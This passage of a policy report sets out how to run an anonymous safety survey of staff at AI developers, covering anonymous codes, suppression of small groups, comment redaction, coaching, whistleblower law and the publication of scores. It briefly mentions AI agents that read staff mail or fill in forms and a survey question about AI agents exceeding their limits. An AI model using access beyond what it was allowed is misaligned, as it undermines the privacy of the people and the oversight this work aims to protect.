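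Suppose *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and the device chooses *m* = 5 as the code and *r* = 2. The device calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 7, to the administrator. The administrator calculates 7⁷ and returns its remainder after division by 33, which is 28. The device halves that to get 14, and the collector checks that 14³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, the code. The administrator sees only 7 and 28, and the collector sees only 5 and 14. Real codes are hundreds of digits long and need extra protection against forgery.

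The administrator can use a different secret number for each reporting unit (a team or group of teams whose results it will show), so that a valid code also proves which unit the respondent belongs to.

| | Open link | Personal link | One-time code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the administrator trace an answer? | No, unless it records network addresses | Yes | No, unless a device or network gives the person away |
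| Can one person answer twice? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the administrator calculate a response rate? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whom can it remind? | Everyone | Only those who have not answered | Everyone |

The scheme is weakest on company devices. A developer that records laptop screens or decrypts web traffic can read the answers as staff type them. Someone with access to the mail system could open an invitation before the employee does and draw the code. The employee would find the invitation used and could complain, but the administrator could not identify the stolen code to cancel it. It could only count the complaints and, if there were many, repeat the survey in that unit. Staff may also let AI agents read their mail and operate their browsers, so an agent could see the invitation or fill in the form.

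Private devices solve most of this, and the invitation can include a QR code that makes switching easy, as in AIWI's survey. But the invitation still arrives through the company's mail. The administrator could text a PIN to private phones, though that would add private numbers to an already sensitive staff list. A better compromise might be to hand out sealed cards with PINs at the office and post them to remote staff.

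Few respondents will check the cryptography themselves, so the administrator should publish the program and let experts the staff trust inspect it before the survey opens.

### Minimum reporting sizes and the subtraction problem

Survey results can reveal what individuals said even when their answers can't be traced. If three people in a team answer a question and the team scores 0%, anyone who sees the result knows how each of them answered. Surveys therefore set a minimum group size for reporting results. The NHS staff survey hides results for groups with fewer than 11 respondents, and the UK Civil Service People Survey and the former US federal survey used a minimum of 10. Commercial software often lets employers set it as low as about five. Ten is a sensible minimum for AI developers because their staff have more to lose than most.

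The minimum group size for publishing a team's results must count respondents, not everyone on the team. Even then, it doesn't protect respondents who all give the same answer. If all 12 respondents in a team say that testers lack authority, a published score of 0% reveals how each of them answered. The administrator can publish "below 10%" instead, so that readers can't rule out that one respondent disagreed.

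A reader can also work out a hidden result by subtraction. Suppose a department has two teams and 30 respondents, of whom 20 answer favourably. One team has 24 respondents, 19 of them favourable. The other has only six, so the administrator hides its result. But anyone can calculate it:

30 − 24 = 6 respondents

20 − 19 = 1 favourable answer

The small team of six scored 17%, so its manager knows that five people did not answer favourably and may have a good idea who the sixth is.

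**Suppressing a second group.** The administrator can also hide the larger team's result and publish only the department's 67%. In a department with teams of 24, 20 and 6, it would hide the results of the two smaller teams. Subtracting the largest team's result from the department's would then reveal only the combined result for the other 26 people. The drawback is that one small team causes a larger team's result to be withheld.

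Rounding to whole percentages offers no protection here, because 67% of the department's 30 answers can only mean 20 favourable ones, and 79% of the team's 24 can only mean 19. Rounding to the nearest five points barely helps. The department would show 65%, meaning 19 or 20 favourable answers, and the team 80%, which can only mean 19, so the hidden team must have had none or one. Rounding to the nearest ten would give 70% and 80%, and the hidden team could then have had anywhere from none to four. But a score that moves only in steps of ten is too coarse for most comparisons between years.

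Before the survey opens, the administrator can divide the company into units that do not overlap, each large enough to get ten respondents easily, and publish no results for smaller groups. A team of eight who test models for biological dangers could share a unit with other testers. Fixing the units in advance also prevents managers from getting results for "engineers in London" and then for "engineers in London with more than two years' service", and comparing the two to work out how the newer engineers answered. Publishing a company's score both with and without its foreign offices creates the same problem, because the difference reveals how the foreign offices answered.

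**Added noise.** The administrator can add a small random number to each count, as the US Census Bureau did with the 2020 census. Suppose that 95% of the time this number is between -3 and 3. A shift of three moves the example company's score by less than 0.2 points, but it moves the score of the department of 30 by ten points. Noise therefore makes the results unreliable for the small units that an inspector most wants to see. The administrator must draw the noise only once for each count, because a reader who saw several versions could average out the noise.

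Fixed reporting units should be the main protection against identification. Where a unit has fewer than ten respondents, its result should be withheld along with a second unit's, so that nobody can work out the missing result by subtraction. Adding random noise suits detailed tables for researchers better than scores used to trigger inspections, because the noise could change whether an inspection happens.

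### Free-text comments

A written comment can explain a poor score, but it can also identify its author. The writer may describe a meeting that only four people attended, or have a recognisable style. In a 2012 study by Arvind Narayanan and colleagues, software that compared anonymous samples of writing with blogs by 100,000 authors picked the right author more than 20% of the time. A developer would find matching comments to authors easier, because it has years of its employees' messages and may have only 30 people to choose from.

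Comments can also reveal secrets, such as how a model was trained or which server has an unrepaired weakness. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. That objection has little force against tick-box answers, which contain only choices the regulator wrote, but it has some force against comments. The core should therefore not include any, and a single optional comment box at the end is enough.

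The administrator should redact the written comments. If the company did it, it would see the raw text and could remove criticism as well as secrets. The regulator may lack the technical knowledge, and its copies may be open to public records requests. The administrator needs one kind of reader to remove names, dates, places and phrasing that could identify someone, and another to remove technical secrets. The second kind should have worked in AI security but no longer have ties to a developer. Neither should use a chatbot run by the company to sort comments about it.

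The readers could then turn the comments into counts, such as 34 people mentioning rushed tests, and give the regulator paraphrases instead of quotations. If they are unsure whether something is a secret, they can describe the type of information to the company's security officer without showing the text. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it, and keep the full text for five years. A survey administrator should publish the same kind of explanation but delete the raw comments within weeks, since keeping them would endanger the people who wrote them.

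The comment box should open with a warning to leave out names, technical details and anything that only a few people know. If a comment describes an imminent danger, the readers should send a paraphrase to the regulator the same day.

### Coaching, pay and reminders

Managers can influence a survey without seeing any answers. In 2008 a recording emerged of staff at Kingston University in London urging psychology students to inflate their answers to the National Student Survey, the UK's official poll of final-year students. The staff warned that employers would think less of the students' degrees if the university came bottom. The body that funded English universities then removed the department from that year's results. The same argument would work at least as well on employees who own shares. A manager at an AI developer can tell them that a poor safety score might reduce the value of their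 shares just before the company sells shares to the public.

Linking pay to survey scores gives managers a personal reason to coach staff on their answers. In a 2003 paper, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt studied Chicago schools, where test results had begun to have greater consequences for pupils and schools. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on tests in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that cheating increased when the stakes rose. A bonus for higher safety survey scores would create the same temptation, even though the surveys have no correct answers to copy.

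Selective reminders are a less visible way to skew the results. One-time codes prevent the administrator from reminding only a contented division, because it can't tell who has answered. However, a manager can still informally ask loyal colleagues whether they have filled in the form.

Jacob and Levitt looked for sudden jumps in a class's results and for blocks of identical answers, and both methods can be used on a survey. Suppose 6% of the example company's respondents choose "strongly agree" for all six opinion questions. In a unit with 40 respondents, two or three people should do so. If 14 did, the probability of that happening by chance would be less than one in ten million. But colleagues share a manager and often the same opinions, so a happy unit could produce the same pattern. The administrator should treat the pattern as a reason to ask questions. A unit that gives very positive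 opinions while many of its members report skipped tests is a stronger sign of coaching, since a manager who coaches people to sound positive may forget the questions about events.

The administrator can also ask whether anyone suggested how to answer. Staff who fear their manager may not say so if asked directly, but a list experiment lets them report it without admitting it individually. A random half of respondents see four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week", and report only how many are true. The other half see the same four plus "A manager suggested how I should answer this survey". If the first half average 1.60 and the second 1.75, about 15% of staff were coached. With 900 people in each half, and answers that vary by about one statement from person to person, the margin of error is nine percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that a company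 has a problem, but not to identify which team has it.

A mandate could include these rules:

- The ban on suggesting answers applies to every manager, who also may not rehearse the questions with staff, watch them respond or ask whether they have responded.
- No bonus, promotion or budget may depend on a score or a response rate. It may depend on what a manager did about last year's results.
- Managers send no reminders of their own.
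- Staff can report coaching to the administrator anonymously while the survey is open.
- If the regulator finds coaching, it publishes the finding beside the score.

Removing a coached score altogether, as happened to Kingston, would let a company hide bad results by getting caught coaching its staff. American drafters also have to comply with the First Amendment. US labour law lets employers express opinions about trade unions as long as they make no threats or promises, and a survey law could apply the same rule. Banning instructions, threats and rewards would be safer than banning managers from mentioning the survey at all.

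### Existing protection against retaliation

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed wrote that the company's communication about their departure had chilled open disagreement about safety. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI replied that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, gives no details of that breach. Employees deciding whether to answer an outside administrator's survey will want to know what the law protects.

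| Source of protection | Who | What they report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's whistleblower section | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the same role who can investigate |
| California's general law (Labor Code 1102.5) | All employees | A breach of any law | A government agency, a superior, a colleague who can investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry |
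| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants and others | A breach of EU law in certain fields, including the AI Act since August 2026 | An internal channel, a designated authority or, in limited cases, the public |
| OpenAI's policy | Everyone who works for OpenAI, including outside workers | Misconduct or an AI safety concern | Internal channels or outside authorities |

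California law strongly protects the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues, and employees can sue for damages. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the Labor Commissioner can fine a company only up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". The institute also finds it unclear which employees handle "the risk of critical safety incidents" and are therefore covered. The phrase might include anyone in information security, or only part of a safety team.

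Contractors have little protection under California's SB 53. Lawmakers removed them from its whistleblower provisions before it passed, according to a California Assembly analysis, so a survey that invites contractors would expose them to a risk the law doesn't cover. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) covers more people, including the self-employed, people working for subcontractors, former staff, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for somebody else's report. Some member states may be slow to apply it to the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

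Company policies go further on paper. OpenAI (2026) prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, including subtle forms such as isolating a person, though it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager could use that exclusion to punish someone. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the non-profit AIWI, calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier developers but finds no binding language that would let an employee enforce it beyond existing law. xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies by then.

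Retaliation can also be financial. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Such a promise would silence the recent leavers whom a survey should question, so the rule that survey answers override confidentiality agreements should also cover promises not to criticise the company.

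### Whether a survey answer is a protected disclosure

Under current law, a survey answer usually isn't a protected disclosure, and whether it is depends partly on the question. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco answers yes to the core question about shortened or skipped safety tests. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so if the framework called for that test, she has disclosed a breach of state law. Her opinion on whether raising a concern would harm her career discloses no breach, so answers to the question most useful to a regulator for measuring fear get the least protection.

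Her next difficulty is the recipient, because a private survey firm is not the Attorney General, a government agency or her superior. If a state agency had hired the firm, she could argue that she was giving information to a public body holding an inquiry. No court appears to have decided this. The general law does help if the company only guesses that she answered. As Kodama and Chen quote it, an employer may not retaliate because it "believes that the employee disclosed or may disclose information". If she answered anonymously, she would therefore not have to prove that she had answered, but she would still have to show that the company suspected a disclosure the law covers.

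In Europe, the Directive defines a report as any oral or written communication of information on breaches, including reasonable suspicions, so a ticked survey box could count as a report. But the Directive protects people only if they use an internal channel, a designated authority or, in limited cases, public disclosure. A company may let an outside firm run its internal channel, but that firm must acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An anonymous survey does neither, so it probably doesn't count as an internal channel. People who reported anonymously and were later identified are also protected only if they used one of these routes.

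OpenAI's policy has a similar gap. It lets staff report to any government body authorised to receive reports but doesn't mention survey firms. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties. In an announcement of the policy, OpenAI adds that staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in protected disclosures. A comment in an outside firm's survey could therefore count as misconduct unless a statute provides otherwise.

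The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors and former employees. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). But it would protect only people who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law or a failure to respond to a specific danger, and most survey answers don't contain such reports.

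The survey statute should protect respondents whatever they answer, and should name the administrator and the collector as lawful recipients of their answers. It should also protect contractors, people who recently left the company, and anyone the company suspects of answering or declining to answer. It should use SB 53's burden of proof and set penalties high enough to matter to a large developer.

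Protection against retaliation should also cover whole teams. If a unit scores 17% on the survey and its director disbands it a month later, no member can show that the director was retaliating for that member's answer, because nobody knows how any individual answered. The statute could let the regulator bring a case on the unit's behalf and require the company to show that it would have closed the unit anyway.

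Even with such a clause, a survey answer is a poor way to report a specific danger, because nobody can ask the respondent what happened. The survey's last page should explain this and list official channels, such as the California Attorney General's hotline. In Europe it could link to the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which lets people answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

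## Deciding what is published and what only the regulator sees

At the end of each round the administrator holds results at five levels of detail, and the law has to settle who may read each of them:

- industry averages, which pool the staff of every developer;
- company scores on each core question;
- results for departments and teams that are large enough to report;
- written comments, which the administrator turns into counts and paraphrases;
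- individual records, each containing one person's complete set of answers.

The possible readers of the survey results are the public, the regulator, the company's board, its staff, and accredited researchers, whom a public body has vetted to work with confidential data. Detailed results make it easier to find a fault, but also to identify the people who pointed it out. Results shown to staff are hard to keep from the public, because a result that 3,000 employees can open will soon reach a journalist.

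The hardest choice is whether to publish each company's scores. Public bodies in England, Australia and Norway all survey staff about safety or risk, but they treat individual employers' scores very differently.

### England, Australia and Norway

The National Health Service (NHS) in England publishes staff survey results for each employer by name, so a nurse choosing between two hospitals can look up what staff at each think. Every NHS trust, a public body that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances, has to take part, and the survey has run every year since 2003, according to Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published*. In autumn 2025, 766,285 people at 238 organisations answered, or 49% of the 1.5 million invited, according to *NHS staff report increasing pressure on staffing levels, wellbeing and engagement* by Picker, the charity that coordinates the survey. The public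 does not see individual questionnaires, although registered researchers can use anonymised answers from some earlier rounds.

Two decades of publishing the NHS survey's results have not produced steady improvement. NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026) reported that none of the 21 sub-scores improved and two worsened. Patient Safety Learning, a charity, saw little sign of progress on reporting incidents and speaking up. Lucina Rolewicz's *Generational divides stark as NHS Staff Survey shows worrying signs* (Nuffield Trust, 2026) noted that staff had less confidence that their organisations act on concerns. These national figures also reflect pay and staff shortages, and they could hide trusts that responded well to a bad result. Every trust's results are public, so there are no unnamed trusts for comparison.

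The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, returns survey results to each firm privately. *Transforming risk culture* reports that its 2021 pilot covered ten insurers with about 11,600 employees and had an average response rate of 62%. Later that year, APRA invited about 165,500 employees of 18 banks and similar lenders to take the survey. *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* gives response rates of 42% at the five largest and 59% at the rest. In a speech that APRA (2022) released, an executive said that the surveys had reached 61 firms and more than 230,000 employees by late 2022, and that APRA had met each firm to discuss its results.

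The Australian public gets general findings and charts that do not name the banks. The findings are informative, showing for example that three-quarters of bank executives believed their employer had committed enough resources to improving risk management, while legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. But in the pilot, scores in the bottom quarter were concentrated in four insurers, which customers cannot identify.

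APRA reported that at most banks, the areas where staff gave low scores were often ones its supervisors already knew to be weak. That suggests staff answered candidly when only their employer and the regulator would see the results. Outsiders can't judge whether the banks have changed. Guerdon Associates, a consultancy, noted in *APRA* (2022) that APRA had not compared the results with its earlier work on bank culture, so nobody could readily see any improvement. APRA had not yet decided when or how often to repeat the survey.

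Norway's offshore safety regulator, now called Havtil, publishes survey results for the industry beside figures on gas leaks, helicopter incidents and injuries, and compares mobile rigs with fixed platforms. In October and November 2025 its contractor, Safetec, collected 6,349 forms from people working offshore. Havtil (2026) puts the response rate at 25.7%, which it calculates from estimated working hours because crews come and go. Havtil promised workers in a set of slides, *RNNP Spørreskjemakartleggingen 2025* (2025), that others would not be able to identify any company or installation without written consent. It is unclear whether "others" includes Havtil's own inspectors. Each installation with more than 25 replies gets its own report, as does each contractor.

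Norwegian workers rated safety somewhat better in 2025 than in 2023, mostly because of improvement on mobile rigs. They also reported less pressure to keep quiet about injuries and incidents that might "mess up the statistics". Publication may have helped, but the survey can't show whether it did, and the number of near misses that could have become major accidents has been stable since 2013. Havtil has to ask about this pressure, which is a warning for anyone planning to publish company scores, because managers judged by a number have a reason to discourage reports that would make it look worse.

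The Norwegian and Australian methods both rely on having many companies. With only six AI developers, an industry average could hide one developer's low score. If five of them scored 80%, 78%, 76%, 74% and 72% and the sixth scored 40%, the public would see an average of 70%. Showing the developers as unnamed dots on a chart would not keep them anonymous. APRA plotted each firm's score against its response rate, so an employee who had heard the response rate at an all-staff meeting could find their employer's dot. A legislator therefore has to choose between naming the developers and telling the public very little.

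### Arguments for publishing company scores

Of all the audiences for published scores, developers probably care most about recruits, because a few thousand specialists can choose between companies. A candidate who learns that only 40% of a company's staff feel safe raising concerns may go elsewhere or ask harder questions at the interview. Published scores would most help candidates who have no friends there to ask. But if cautious people avoid the company with the worst score, it will be left with fewer staff who would object to a hasty release.

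Customers may put less pressure on companies than campaigners hope, but companies may respond to publication anyway. Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler compared Wisconsin hospitals whose quality scores appeared in a public report with hospitals that received their scores privately and others that received none. They found in 2003 that publication led hospitals to do more about their low scores, and in 2005 that care in the reported area had improved. The hospitals in the public report did not lose patients to competitors, and their managers appear to have acted to protect their reputation. But the study measured clinical results, which are harder than survey answers to improve by talking to the people who supply the data.

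There is a little evidence from AI companies. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after public pressure over its restrictive exit agreements, according to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to other developers to publish theirs. AIWI evaluated the published policy with a group of experts and sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership, and OpenAI later expanded the policy. This is AIWI's own account of its influence, and a better policy does not guarantee better treatment of whistleblowers. Max Tegmark made a similar claim about the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, telling Axios it was "already having an impact in internal discussions". But the institute's reviewers found in the same edition that four leading companies had weakened their commitments to pause.

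Investors and legislators would use the scores to check what companies claim. Californian state senator Josh Becker wants major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the amount publicly and have it independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). A company could meet such a target by relabelling ordinary work as safety research, but it would find it harder to explain why most of its staff said the last release left too little time for testing. Politicians would also quote whichever score suited them. Publishing the full set of answers would make that easier to expose but wouldn't prevent it.

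Publication also guards against a passive regulator, because if only an agency sees a poor score, nobody else can ask why it did nothing. The public inquiry into Stafford Hospital, where patients suffered terrible neglect between 2005 and 2009, listed patient and staff surveys among the warning signs at the time. Publishing the surveys did not save those patients, but it left a dated record that made it harder for the responsible bodies to argue that nobody could have known. However, a regulator may treat publication as a substitute for action, so a law should not leave the response to a bad score to public pressure.

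### Arguments against, and how far they hold

Employees who own shares have a motive to flatter their employer. If an engineer holds $2 million in shares and a bad score lowers the share price by 1%, she loses $20,000. But changing her answer from unfavourable to favourable would raise the example company's score by only 0.06 points, so lying would protect almost none of that money. Staff are more likely to soften their answers out of loyalty or because a manager has coached them. In a department of 30 respondents, one changed answer moves the score by more than three points, which is a good reason not to publish department results.

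Companies can also improve a published number by changing whom it covers. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, surgeons operated on healthier patients. A developer could similarly move critics out of the surveyed group or let them leave, so the rules on which staff and leavers the survey covers matter more when scores are public.

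A regulator could test whether publication inflates answers. The administrator would tell a random half of the example company's staff that the public will see their combined score, and tell the other half that only the regulator will see theirs. It would then keep both promises. If 70% of the 900 respondents in the first half answered favourably and 62% of the 900 in the second, publication would have raised the score by eight points, give or take about 4.5 points. Colleagues would tell each other what they had been promised, which would shrink the difference, and the promise of secrecy could not be relied on without a secrecy clause in the statute. The published score would also be based on half as many answers. A regulator might accept the smaller sample for one year to find out how far it can trust the scores from other years.

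Some staff may not respond if they know that what they say could publicly harm their employer. Response rates are weak evidence against this. The NHS survey names every employer and got a 49% response rate. Among surveys that named none, the Australian ones got between 42% and 62%, and the Norwegian one got about 26%. If publication deterred many people, the NHS rate would probably not be in the middle. But the surveys covered groups as different as nurses, bankers and rig crews, and Norway calculates its rate differently. Publication could even encourage replies from people who doubt a private report would change anything.

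Rankings are the weakest part of the case for publication. The example company's score is 65% with a 60% response rate, so the score for all its covered staff could be anywhere from 39% to 79%. For a rival with a score of 62% and a 90% response rate, the range is 56% to 66%. A league table would put the example company first, although nobody can tell from these figures which company's staff are more favourable overall.

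Combining several questions into one score adds another problem, because the order can depend on the weights. Take the invented companies Alder and Birch again:

| Question or combination | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| I can raise a concern without harming my career | 70% | 55% |
| Safety testers can delay a release | 50% | 68% |
| Average, both questions equal | 60% | 61.5% |
| Average, careers question counting for 60% | 62% | 60.2% |

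Birch ranks first if the questions count equally, and Alder ranks first if the careers question counts a little more. Companies will dispute any choice of weights. Mistral, which received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios that the method penalises developers who let customers download and adapt their models. A regulator can decline to rank companies, but newspapers will rank them anyway, as British newspapers rank schools by exam results. The regulator can at least print the range beside each score, so that careful reporters see when a difference means nothing.

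A bad score could also disrupt a share sale. KALW reported in October that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, in what was expected to be the largest stock market debut ever. The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also planning a sale within the year. A low score, perhaps caused by a badly worded question, might cost a company billions of dollars if it were published a week before the company set its share price. But investors have a fair claim to know if staff fear reporting faults. If the score stayed private, the company's directors would know something that buyers did not, and its lawyers would have to decide whether to mention it in the prospectus. Announcing the publication date a year ahead would let a company plan its sale around the survey.

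### Freedom of information and trade secrets

A regulator may not be able to keep unpublished results confidential for long. Freedom of information laws let anyone request records that a public body holds, and the body has to release them unless an exemption applies. A journalist or a rival company could ask for the department results.

The US federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from a person or company. Survey percentages fit this exemption poorly, because employees supply the answers and the administrator calculates the percentages. The act's privacy exemption might protect the result of a team of 12 but is very unlikely to protect that of a department of 200. Congress could settle the matter by listing the secret results in the survey statute, which would have to expressly cite subsection (b)(3), the paragraph of the act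 that recognises other secrecy laws, because that is required of any statute passed since 2009. States, including California, need their own secrecy clauses.

Leaving the individual records with a contractor only partly protects them from public disclosure. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that the public could not use the Freedom of Information Act to demand data from a privately run, federally funded medical study, because the agency had never obtained the data. But since 2007 the act has covered records that a contractor maintains for an agency for records management. The contract should therefore give the regulator no right to the individual records, and the statute creating the survey should exempt them in case a court rules that the act covers them anyway.

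APRA avoids these arguments because the law that established it makes the information it collects about supervised firms secret and exempts that information from Australia's freedom of information law. The European Commission has less certain protection. It can refuse to release documents if doing so would harm a company's commercial interests or an inspection, but it must release them if there is an overriding public interest. A requester could argue that evidence of danger from an AI model meets that test. Havtil does not explain in its slides whether it could keep its promise to workers if somebody requested an installation's report under Norwegian law.

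A secrecy clause can also be too broad. If it covered "all information from the survey", a regulator could use it to withhold company scores that embarrassed the regulator. The statute should list what is secret and require the regulator to publish the rest, with no power to waive that duty. It can also include a provision like the one in Britain's freedom of information law that lets a public body refuse a request for information it already plans to publish. That would stop journalists and investors from getting company scores early.

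Trade secrets are a smaller problem, because percentages from tick-box answers reveal few of them. Headcounts by department are more sensitive. If a table showed that a developer had invited 40 people in biological testing and 600 in a new robotics division, rivals could see where it was investing. The public needs the company's total number of covered staff to make sense of the response rate, but it does not need the number in each department.

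Security is a better reason for withholding some company scores. If 25% of respondents at one developer and 4% at another reported seeing someone bypass a security rule, a thief would know which developer to target. The same concern applies, more weakly, to the question about AI agents that exceed their limits. For these two questions, the public should see only the industry average, while the regulator sees every company's score.

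### A model release table

Some companies already accept the principle of separate channels for the public and the regulator. Anthropic's draft federal bill would make developers' safety plans and reports on new models public but send reports of major incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). For audits, Brundage and colleagues propose summaries or redacted versions for outsiders and full reports for boards, executives and sometimes regulators. A staff survey could divide its results in the same spirit:

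| Result | Public | Regulator | Company board | Staff | Accredited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry averages, including by type of job | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company scores on 13 core questions | Yes | Four weeks early | One week early | Same day as public | Same day as public |
| Company scores on security rules and AI agents | No | Yes | Own company's | No | No |
| Department results | No | Units with 10 or more respondents | Units with 25 or more | Own unit's, if it has 25 or more | No |
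| Comments | Number of people raising each theme | Paraphrases | Number of people raising each theme | Same as public | No |
| Individual records | No | No | No | No | No copies, but the administrator runs their analyses |

The board's threshold for department results is 25, which is close to Havtil's. It is higher than the regulator's because managers know their staff and can punish them. If a unit falls below the threshold, the administrator would merge it with a neighbour in the board's version so that nobody could work out its result by subtraction. The regulator gets the results first so that inspectors can ask for test records before the company knows what its staff reported.

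Individual records need the strictest rule. Even with company names removed, a researcher could identify the example company by counting 1,800 records with the same code and matching that to its published number of respondents. It is safer for researchers to send their calculations to the administrator, which runs them and returns only totals. They could still test, for instance, whether staff who fear for their careers report fewer concerns.

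The statute should fix the publication date, and even the hour. The NHS published its 2024 results at 9:30am on 13 March 2025, according to NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England*. An American regulator could publish every company's scores at once, before the stock markets open. Four months after the survey closes is a realistic deadline. Havtil closed its 2025 survey on 23 November and completed its report on 25 March, while APRA took about eleven months to publish the findings from its bank survey. If the regulator missed the date, the administrator would publish the scores. The few directors who see a score a week early should not trade in the company's shares that week.

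Beside each score, readers need to see how many people the administrator invited and how many answered. NHS England (2026) gives these counts for one organisation. The contractor sent questionnaires to 15,085 staff, removed those who had left or were otherwise ineligible to reach 14,981, and received 9,900 usable replies, a response rate of 66%. The counts can be confusing even in a well-documented survey. Patient Safety Learning counts 729,423 participants in the 2025 NHS survey, about 37,000 fewer than Picker does for the same 238 organisations, perhaps because the two sources treat incomplete answers differently. A published rule for counting answers would explain the gap.

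A published entry for the example company might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | I can raise a safety concern without harming my career here |
| Favourable score | 65% (1,170 of 1,800 respondents) |
| All answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" | 25%, 40%, 15%, 13%, 7% |
| Response rate | 60% (1,800 of 3,000 invited) |
| Possible score for all covered staff | 39% to 79% |

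The regulator should not withhold a score because few people answered, since a company could then hide a bad result by discouraging staff from replying. Readers will see the effect of a low response rate in the wider range. The regulator should also release the figures as tables that anyone can download. Havtil's English summary of the 2025 results gives the number of safety statements that improved as 14 in one chapter, 6 in another and 13 in a third, and a reader would need the underlying figures to find out which is right.

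The regulator would publish no overall score, grade or ranking. For each question, it would list companies alphabetically, with the previous year's result where the wording has not changed. It should also state, as APRA does, that the results are employees' responses and not the regulator's assessment of the company. Otherwise a company with strong results could present them as official approval.

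Each company could add a reply of up to, say, 300 words, which the regulator would print beside the scores. Replies help readers when a company has a good explanation for its scores, for example that it merged two divisions a month before the survey. Replies must be optional, partly because of the limits on compelled speech. The administrator should refuse to print any speculation about who gave the unfavourable answers. Requests to correct factual errors would not delay publication.

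## Setting how often the survey runs

If the survey runs yearly and the regulator publishes results four months after each round closes, the published answers will be 16 months old by the time new ones replace them. A developer may have changed its models and many of its managers in that time. More frequent rounds would give fresher figures, but each one costs money and adds to survey fatigue among staff. The administrator can limit that burden by inviting only some of the staff each time, but then the scores are less precise.

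Brundage and colleagues recommend that audits of AI companies include periodic in-depth assessments of things that change slowly, including safety culture, and extra reviews after new releases and serious incidents. A staff survey could follow much the same schedule.

### The smallest change a survey can detect

Suppose 70% of the example company's respondents answer a question favourably one year and 67% the next. Some of that fall could be luck, because a slightly different set of people answered. Treat the two rounds as independent random samples, and let *p* be the favourable score and *n* the number of respondents in each round. A change stands out from sampling error at the 95% level if it is larger than

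1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 1,800, the result is 1.96 × √(0.42 ÷ 1,800), or about 3 percentage points. If nobody had changed their mind, a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in twenty.

| Respondents in each round | Example | Smallest change that stands out | Real change that would stand out four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | Whole company, yearly | 3 points | 4 points |
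| 450 | Whole company, quarterly sample | 6 points | 9 points |
| 100 | One department, yearly | 13 points | 18 points |
| 25 | The same department, quarterly sample | 25 points | 36 points |

The last column matters because chance can also hide a real change. If opinion fell by 3 points, a yearly survey would show a clear fall only about half the time.

Suppose the company switches to quarterly samples of 450 and scores 72%, 67%, 71% and 68%. A newspaper could report a five-point slump in spring and a four-point recovery in summer, but both changes are below the six-point limit for samples of this size. If opinion fell from 70% to 66%, a yearly survey would detect it about three times in four, while a comparison of two quarterly samples would detect it only about once in four. Pooling the four quarters restores the three-point limit, but the regulator then has to wait a year for the answer.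 For a department of 100 respondents, a quarterly sample could miss a 20-point fall. A team of 24 respondents would have about six in each sample, too few for the administrator to report.

Quarterly samples can detect large shifts, as well as smaller shifts in large groups. If opinion at the example company fell from 70% to 60%, quarterly samples would detect the drop within a few months nearly nine times in ten. With 12,000 respondents a year across all developers, or 3,000 a quarter, a change of about 2.3 points in the industry average would stand out.

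These limits are only a guide. Many of the same people answer each year, so the comparison is more precise than the formula suggests. The administrator can't measure how much more precise, because one-time codes prevent it from matching people's answers across years. The formula also doesn't account for non-response bias. Suppose 300 of the 1,800 respondents tire of the survey and stop answering, and half of those 300 had answered favourably. The score rises from 70% to 74% although nobody has changed their mind, and under the formula the rise would count as a real change.

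### Every year, every two years or every quarter

| Schedule | Invitations per person | Smallest clear change in a company's score | Age of the latest published answers when new ones appear |
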